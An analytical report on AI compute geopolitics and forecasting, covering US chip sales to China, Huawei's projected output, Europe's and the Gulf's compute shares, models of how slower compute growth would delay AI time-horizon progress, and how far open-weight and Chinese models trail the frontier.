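Supporters of denying chips to China argue that compute is its one serious weakness in AI. McGuire says that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so selling it chips gives away the only large American advantage. He calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split equally, the chips would have given Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance 750,000 each, enough for each company to build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest operating when McGuire wrote.

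Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that refusing to sell them creates a market for Huawei. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers lose revenue and the customer feedback they need to improve, and developers keep writing software for American chips. The administration says sales raise American companies' market share and still preserve their hardware lead. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market.

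Researchers at Epoch AI give the feedback argument some support, although they think the controls have worked. Chinese laboratories that cannot get Nvidia chips have to push Huawei's to their limits, and in doing so they find software faults that Huawei can then fix. This process is at an early stage. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

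IFP replies that American sales would add to China's supply without reducing Huawei's, because Huawei already sells all it can make and Beijing can require companies to buy from it. This argument is convincing as long as manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's output, but it will be less so if Chinese production grows enough that Huawei has to look for customers. The events of 2026 also weaken the case for the sales strategy, because the United States cannot keep China dependent on chips that Beijing does not let in.

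A third policy would allow sales but limit them by the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below its estimate of the present one. It also proposes limiting exports to chips no better than the best that China makes in large numbers, so that China would not benefit automatically from American progress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop all sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

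Officials have to decide what counts as Chinese compute before they can use a ratio. About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's total are in China, and the rest are rented. If the United States has 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, its lead is about 8 to 1 over the compute inside China and about 5 to 1 when rented compute is included. Moolenaar's rule would stop all sales at either ratio. The AI Frontiers commentary would allow some sales, because it puts the ratio between 9 and 12.

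Small errors in the estimates also have large effects on the permitted sales. With IFP's figures for 2026 production and smuggling, a target of 9 to 1 would allow sales of about 500,000 H200s, but it would allow none if Chinese factories produced twice as much as IFP assumed. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 chips to 800,000. The commentary acknowledges this problem and warns that chips sold by mistake would remain in use for years.

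A ratio is still a better guide than the chip's age or the number sold in the United States, because it measures what both sides say they care about. But officials would have to set quotas well below what their central estimate allows, and at present that would mean selling few chips or none.

### How much Huawei can supply by 2031

All three policies depend on how many chips China can make without American help. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, with less than 4% of the computing power. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

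Even this output depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips have Chinese-made HBM, and half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
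|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI considers the smuggling case implausible because it would require smuggling more than $40 billion of memory in a year. The 2030 case is a rough calculation that assumes China's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold in four years. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, reaching about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

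As memory supply grows, the weakness of the chips themselves will hold Huawei back more. Without EUV lithography machines, its manufacturer cannot make transistors much smaller. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuitry instead, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and does not plan an AI chip of this kind until 2030. It hopes to match the transistor density of a much more advanced process by 2031.

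Large chips are much harder to stack than small ones. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies work, only 12% of full-size AI dies made the same way would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with only about 1% of the AI stacks. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, with denser circuits in each layer.

Supporters of denial can therefore expect a large lead until at least 2028 if the controls on memory and chipmaking tools hold. The uncertainty grows quickly after that, because Huawei's output rises more than tenfold in two years in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Europe 2031 projects that China's share of world AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, or about 56 gigawatts. At the efficiency of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a million H100-equivalents draw about two gigawatts, so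 56 gigawatts would power about 28 million. China could reach that total only with large imports or with output close to Epoch AI's optimistic case.

### Europe at 5% or 15%

Europe can buy American chips, so its governments influence its share of the world's AI compute mainly by deciding how quickly companies can build there and how much public money to spend. Europe 2031 assumes that this share is now about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. In its default scenario, the share rises to 8% in 2028 and falls back to slightly above 5% in 2031, when the United States has just under 70%.

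The project bases this on a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It forecasts that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37% of it in France and 9% each in Norway and Germany. The default scenario assumes that companies complete most of the announced projects and that policy becomes no more ambitious.

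The peak in 2028 looks optimistic. If world capacity is 125 to 207 gigawatts that year, in line with the project's slowing growth rates, an 8% share would be 10 to 17 gigawatts. Europe would have to expand its capacity at least fivefold in about two years, but large data centres and their power supplies often take longer than that to build.

In the ambitious scenario, Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15%, still well below its 25% share of the world economy. That would be about 56 gigawatts in 2031, or 35 gigawatts more than in the default scenario. Most of the added capacity would open in 2030 and 2031 because it takes time to build. The project would rely on Nordic hydropower, French nuclear power and Iberian solar power, and on old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that still have large grid connections.

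With the world total fixed, the United States' share would fall by about nine percentage points and China's by about one and a half, while the Gulf states would get fewer chips than in the default scenario. Europe 2031 assumes that European governments could use their place in the supply chain, including ASML's lithography machines, to obtain more American chips. Washington would have to accept this, although its policy is to preserve its lead in compute.

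The public money now planned would not pay for such an expansion. The European programme for "AI gigafactories", which are very large shared data centres, amounts to €30 billion and is mostly unfunded (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Anthropic's recent financing covers up to $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of Google's chips. At that price, €30 billion would buy the chips for about one gigawatt, and the chips for 35 gigawatts would cost more than a trillion dollars. The 15% scenario therefore depends on private investment, much of it American.

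This weakens one of the project's main arguments for a larger share. Europe 2031 says that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a lot of compute. European governments could tax or regulate American-owned data centres on their territory, but the owners would still decide which customers to serve, and the United States could still restrict the next generation of chips.

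### The Gulf, India and countries with almost no AI compute

Large announcements have so far been a poor guide to how many chips the Gulf states receive. In May 2025 President Trump promised partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates involving millions of Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins reports that the first approvals took six months and covered 35,000 chips. The American commerce secretary had reportedly delayed the approvals until the Emirates followed through on promises to invest in the United States, and officials had security concerns.

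The Gulf states have the money and energy to host large amounts of AI compute, but they need American approval for each stage of expansion. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. At two to three kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 to 100 megawatts, about 1% of that total. But McGuire calculates that 35,000 of these chips have as much processing power as half of the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025.

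India has announced projects of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. If companies complete them all, India will have a little over 1% of the world's AI compute in 2031. Its government also subsidises chip rental for start-ups and researchers through the IndiaAI Mission. Such subsidies can give a university group or a small company access that it could not afford at market prices, but they do little to change the country's share of world compute.

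Germany, Japan and France have long been among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that they had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in May 2025. Technology companies, most of them American, had outspent the public supercomputing centres.

Countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022, going by Epoch AI's import data. Much of that went to Europe and a few other places. Europe 2031 projects that the rest of the world's share will reach about 11% by 2031, but the countries it lists as planning large data centres are mostly in the Gulf and Asia, along with Canada, Brazil and Australia, and none of them is in Africa.

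Most countries with almost no AI compute face other obstacles before American licensing. At $40,000 per chip, including the server and a share of the building, 500 H100s would cost $20 million. Renting that many from Amazon at the reserved price of $31 an hour for eight would cost about $17 million a year. A country with steady demand, a reliable megawatt of power and the staff to run a cluster could therefore save money by buying, usually within two years. Many countries lack one of these and will have to rent compute or pay foreign companies for access to their models. They have little leverage over those companies or the companies' governments, so their best protection is being able to switch between suppliers in different countries.

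## How much AI progress slows when compute growth slows

A laboratory that gets less compute than it planned for may still improve its models on schedule if its researchers find better methods to make up the difference. If finding those methods requires many large experiments, a chip shortage slows the search as well as training. But if it mainly requires thinking and writing code, and AI does more and more of that work, progress could stay fast with little new hardware.

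Most estimates of this slowdown measure AI progress by time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates horizons from more than a hundred software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled roughly every seven months.

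### A model in which progress keeps pace with compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that halving the growth rate of a laboratory's compute also halves the growth rate of its time horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold yearly growth gives twofold yearly growth.

Their first step is to make the horizon *Y* depend on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

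*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. If *g* stands for the growth rate of each quantity, then

*g*_Y = γ(*g*_C + *g*_A)

The second step explains where efficiency comes from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation, with experiment compute *E* as the only input:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ is the return on more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. If *E*^λ grows faster than *A*^β, progress speeds up, which makes *A*^β grow faster too. Progress settles at a steady rate when the two grow equally fast, so that β*g*_A = λ*g*_E. At the current rate of compute growth, reaching that steady rate takes months.

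The last step assumes that laboratories split compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so both grow at the same rate *g*. Substituting for *g*_A gives

*g*_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*

If γ, λ and β are constant, the horizon grows at a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate. The case for a constant γ is that horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. If a given increase in compute had been adding less and less to the horizon, horizon growth should have slowed.

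Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from an earlier study of OpenAI. The multiple is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89. If compute grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would grow 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. That matches the pace METR measured up to 2025.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, and the slope should be the same for model families built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. The researchers used 30 data points, measuring horizons directly for some Llama results and inferring the rest from benchmark scores.

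They then fitted one common slope but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. This slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The points level off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

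The fit is good, but two families provide little evidence about today's best models, and the test covers only the first half of the argument. It compares models built with the same methods, so it cannot show how experiment compute affects the discovery of new methods. A curve that flattens at the top still fits better than a straight line after the adjustment, with an R² of 0.972.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press in 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

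The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach a given task length later at that reliability, so more of the wait falls in the period when compute grows slowly. If returns to compute diminish, the delays grow further. A one-week horizon then arrives seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast.

### What changes when research labour counts

The proportional rule depends on leaving researchers out of the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own methods without more hardware. If research labour matters and its supply keeps growing, a compute shortage slows progress less than the rule predicts.

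In an appendix, they replace *E* with a combination of experiment compute and labour *L*, *E*^(1−α)*L*^α. The horizon's growth rate becomes

*g*_Y = γ[(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α))*g* + (λ/β)α*g*_L]

The earlier study estimates α, the weight on labour, at about 0.67, and OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. With those values, Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. The difference is small because training still needs compute and because staff numbers grow slowly. It disappears if investors cut hiring along with chip purchases.

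AI research labour could grow much faster than staff numbers. The table shows the equation's results for the human case and for a hypothetical case in which effective labour (human plus AI) grows tenfold a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in research labour | Yearly growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 8.6 months |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
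| 4-fold | 10-fold | 4.5-fold | 5.6 months |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 2.9-fold | 7.7 months |

With tenfold growth in labour, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth rate by 28%. Horizons in the last row grow faster than those in the first, even though compute grows half as fast. A surge in AI labour could therefore hide the effect of a compute shortage from anyone tracking only the trend in capabilities.

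In the equation, labour can substitute for experiments without limit, which is doubtful. A thousand AI researchers with one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, caps the gain in research effort from more coding labour alone at 15-fold in its own model.

The project assumes, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. At that rate, a laboratory that lost half of its experiment compute would lose about a quarter of its research effort. The project expects a hundred times as much human coding labour to raise research effort only two- or threefold. Since experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. This gives compute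 much more weight than the α of 0.67 does. However, the two estimates cover slightly different kinds of labour, and a hundred extra programmers add much less than a few exceptional researchers.

The project also ran its full model with all growth in training and experiment compute stopped. In a baseline where AI fully automates coding in 2030 (later than the project now expects), stopping growth at the start of 2027 delayed this until 2039, a wait of twelve years instead of three. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 lengthened the wait from 1.2 years to 2.2. The later stop causes a shorter delay because laboratories have already accumulated more chips and have less progress left to make. The effect is also gradual. A laboratory that stops expanding keeps all its chips, so it loses nothing at first, but its research falls behind as it misses the experiments it would have run on new chips.

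### Progress sped up in 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

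Some of this acceleration began before AI could do much research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, started rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step using reinforcement learning. After its initial training on text, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

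A laboratory that adds reinforcement learning can improve its models quickly at first, because it can expand a training stage that previously used very little compute. Early in 2026, when time horizons were already growing about tenfold a year, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of compute. Late in 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown.

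METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that AI doing research probably caused most of this speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

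Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have sped up later than OpenAI because it started large-scale reinforcement learning later. On this account, progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, so each company sped up only once.

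The cause of the acceleration matters for compute planning. If AI labour produced it, a laboratory short of chips could keep some of it. If reinforcement learning did, the gains came from a new way to use compute, so a shortage would affect them directly.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts METR's explanation and concludes that more labour has already doubled the speed of progress without running into a compute limit. That would rule out the view, held by some economists, that experiments already limit progress so tightly that extra labour adds almost nothing. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck is plausible later. Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing fourfold a year over this period, so its AI researchers had a rapidly growing supply of chips to experiment with.

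### Pretraining loss and smaller training runs

Two laboratories have also published data on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company tested on its own unpublished code. Loss, expressed as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

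Ordinary growth in compute could hardly explain such a sudden change. But *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use compute it already had. On this account, the sharp fall is mostly catching up, so it is weak evidence of what the company could do with fewer chips.

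Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that the loss of Anthropic's best released models was 0.313 in March 2023, 0.279 in February 2025 and 0.250 in April 2026, an average fall of about 0.02 a year. Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. Loss therefore fell at a rate of about 0.04 a year after April, although comparing an unreleased model with a released one exaggerates the change. The two companies use different test data, so their absolute figures are not comparable, but Anthropic's curve became only about twice as steep in 2026, not seven times.

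Loss is also an unreliable guide to what finished models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scores far higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found no acceleration in the ECI matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, though Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis.

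Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any one training run.

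An H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A laboratory with that much compute could do such a run with a small part of it, so even a severe shortage would not prevent it from training a model.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the 10²⁶ FLOPs figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply there notes that it covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may exceed it. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because running experiments and producing artificial training data use so much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that AI-led research still depends on compute, though he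 expects such research to speed up progress even if training runs barely grow.

So the disclosure is evidence against a close link between progress and training compute, but it doesn't show how much progress depends on experiment compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if a laboratory kept its training runs the same size while its experiment compute grew fourfold a year, its horizon would grow only 1.8-fold a year. If Anthropic's training runs have grown slowly, the return on experiments or on AI labour must be much higher than in the model.

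### Methods that work best at large scale

Progress that seems to come from better methods may still depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that other improvements from the published literature contributed less than another factor of ten.

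To find the rest, they compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM at several scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms may have come from these two changes becoming more valuable as models grew.

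If this still holds, a slowdown in training compute would also shrink the measured gains from methods, and the proportional rule would be roughly right, though for a different reason. But there is little evidence that it has held recently. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a modern model's size, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't be repeated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, also looked for methods whose benefits grow with scale and found their effect negligible, although it relied on published results rather than controlled experiments.

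*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with the compute they already had. Finding such methods would reduce the slowdown in AI progress, but only after some delay, and nobody knows how many remain to be found.

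Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale distorts yearly estimates of efficiency gains much less than estimates covering a decade. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, matching the result with the old methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models.

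Companies have not published the measurements that would replace these invented numbers. Even a small correction would compound over time. A gain of 3.3-fold a year comes to 36-fold over three years, while 2.5-fold a year comes to 16-fold. A planner can mostly ignore the effect of scale for a one-year delay in chip deliveries, but it matters for a slowdown that lasts until 2030.

### Comparing the model with events since 2023

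World chip sales seem to contradict the proportional rule. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year after that, which means the growth rate halved on a logarithmic scale. If the growth of horizons had slowed in proportion, their doubling time would have risen from seven months to 14, but it fell to 3.6 months.

But the rule is about compute at the laboratories that build the best models, where growth did not slow in the same way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing three- to fourfold a year as they took a larger share of the world's chips. A slowdown in world supply can take years to reach these laboratories.

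The rule still predicts too little progress when it uses the laboratories' own figures. At those growth rates, it predicts 2.6- to 3.4-fold growth in horizons, but METR measures tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, progress is about twice as fast as predicted.

Adding labour to the equation does not plausibly explain the gap. For horizons to grow tenfold a year while compute grows fourfold, effective research labour would have to grow about 170-fold. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold and fourfold, both from reports that urge caution. Reinforcement learning has probably raised γ, the effect of effective compute on the horizon, above what data from Llama and Qwen suggest. METR's change of tasks may also explain part of the gap.

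The model is therefore wrong about the pace of progress, but its prediction about a compute slowdown is untested, because no leading laboratory's compute growth has slowed. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow quickly until about 2028. A one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) is only 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the current rate, models would reach it in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. The gap between the paper's dates of 2029 and 2033 is now more useful as an example of how delays build up than as a forecast.

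### Values to use in a scenario

A planner needs to estimate separately how fast AI would progress without a slowdown in compute growth and how much of that speed a slowdown would remove. The first estimate could reasonably be anywhere between METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months and its older one of seven months. Progress could return to the seven-month rate if the gains from reinforcement learning run out.

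A defensible estimate is that halving the growth of a laboratory's compute slows its progress by between a quarter and a half. The slowdown is a half if progress slows in proportion to compute growth, and the estimate that includes human researchers is only slightly lower. It is a quarter only if AI research labour grows very fast and substitutes well for experiments. If compute stopped growing, the labour equation gives a slowdown of 55% to 86%, and the AI Futures Project's two runs give about 45% and 75%.

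The low end of the range fits a short slowdown, because a laboratory keeps its existing chips and can shift some of them from other work. The high end fits a slowdown that lasts several years, when the experiments the laboratory couldn't run and the methods that need larger scale start to matter. Larger effects are possible if returns to compute diminish, but the evidence for that comes from the same two model families.

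The table shows how long models would take to go from a 27-hour to a one-month horizon if a laboratory's compute growth halved at once and the effect were immediate.

| Doubling time without a slowdown | No slowdown | Progress slows by a quarter | Progress slows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 7 months | 18 months | 25 months | 37 months |

At the current pace, even the larger effect delays a one-month horizon by less than a year. The total wait would then be about as long as it would be at the 2019 to 2025 pace with no slowdown. So if horizons were doubling every seven months in 2027, that alone would not show whether the cause was a chip shortage or the end of easy gains from reinforcement learning.

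## Whether a lead in compute becomes a lead in models and markets

A laboratory whose compute grows slowly progresses more slowly than it otherwise would, but it does not necessarily lose ground to competitors with more chips. It may be able to copy their methods, or sell a cheaper model that most customers find good enough. People who expect a compute lead to last usually think it reinforces itself. Phillips-Robins argues that more chips lead to better AI products, which bring in revenue to pay for more research, so a country's advantage compounds.

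### Five links and where they can break

A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, which help it build better models. Better models attract more users, and the revenue from those users pays for more compute.

Any step from compute to experiments, better models, customers, revenue and more chips can fail. Compute used for other work, such as choosing advertisements, isn't available for experiments. Experiments give no lasting lead if competitors can copy the results. A better model may not win customers if a cheaper one is good enough, or if the law deters them from using it. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects the US government to deter regulated companies from using Chinese models by creating legal uncertainty rather than banning the models. Users who download a model and run it themselves bring in little revenue. Companies with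 enough revenue to buy chips still can't get them if a government blocks the sale, as happened to Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 in 2026.

Suppose one laboratory has *R* times as much compute as another, and one trip round the loop turns that ratio into *R*^e. The exponent *e* is the product of five exponents, one for each link. If each is 0.9, the small losses compound to make *e* 0.59, and a tenfold lead shrinks to 3.9-fold. If each is 1.02, the same tenfold lead grows to 12.7-fold.

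Nobody has measured these exponents. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a weak guess that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories has not changed much. That would fit an *e* close to 1, but also a weaker loop in which investors and export controls kept the American laboratories ahead.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days since that model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight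 model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its general capability index, the ECI, and several narrower tests listed in its *Open-weight models*. Two other sources cover cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

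| Measure | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Open-weight and closed | 3 months |
| ECI, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open-weight and closed | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | Open-weight and closed | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | Open-weight and closed | 6–7 months |
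| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed | About 7 months |
| ECI, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Chinese and American | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open-weight and closed | 8–10 months |

Open-weight and Chinese models overlap but are not the same group. Ergo is American, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

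There is little sign that these lags are growing. Epoch AI put the general open-weight lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks, where it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap is broadly unchanged. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, came six months earlier than many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model to get so close to the best American ones.

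The difference in ability between two models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model three months behind the leader could handle tasks about three-quarters as long. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it can handle tasks only a little over half as long. On the Progress Index, the score of the best public closed model rose 14 points between early June and early September, then 31 by early December.

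Counting backwards also leaves out the forward-looking gap, which is scaling01's term in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* for the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. For Kimi's successors, this is the time they will need to reach Claude Fable 5.2's 368 points, and nobody will know it until one of them gets there.

### How large the compute gap is

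The gap in compute is much wider than lags of a few months might suggest. The United States has roughly five to eight times as much compute as China, depending on whether rented chips count. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

Individual sites differ as much. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents now to 141,000 in early 2028. The site currently has 170 megawatts of power, 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre. Horinger is much further behind in computing power because its chips do less work per watt. If Colossus 2 gets about 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, Horinger has about 7% of its computing power.

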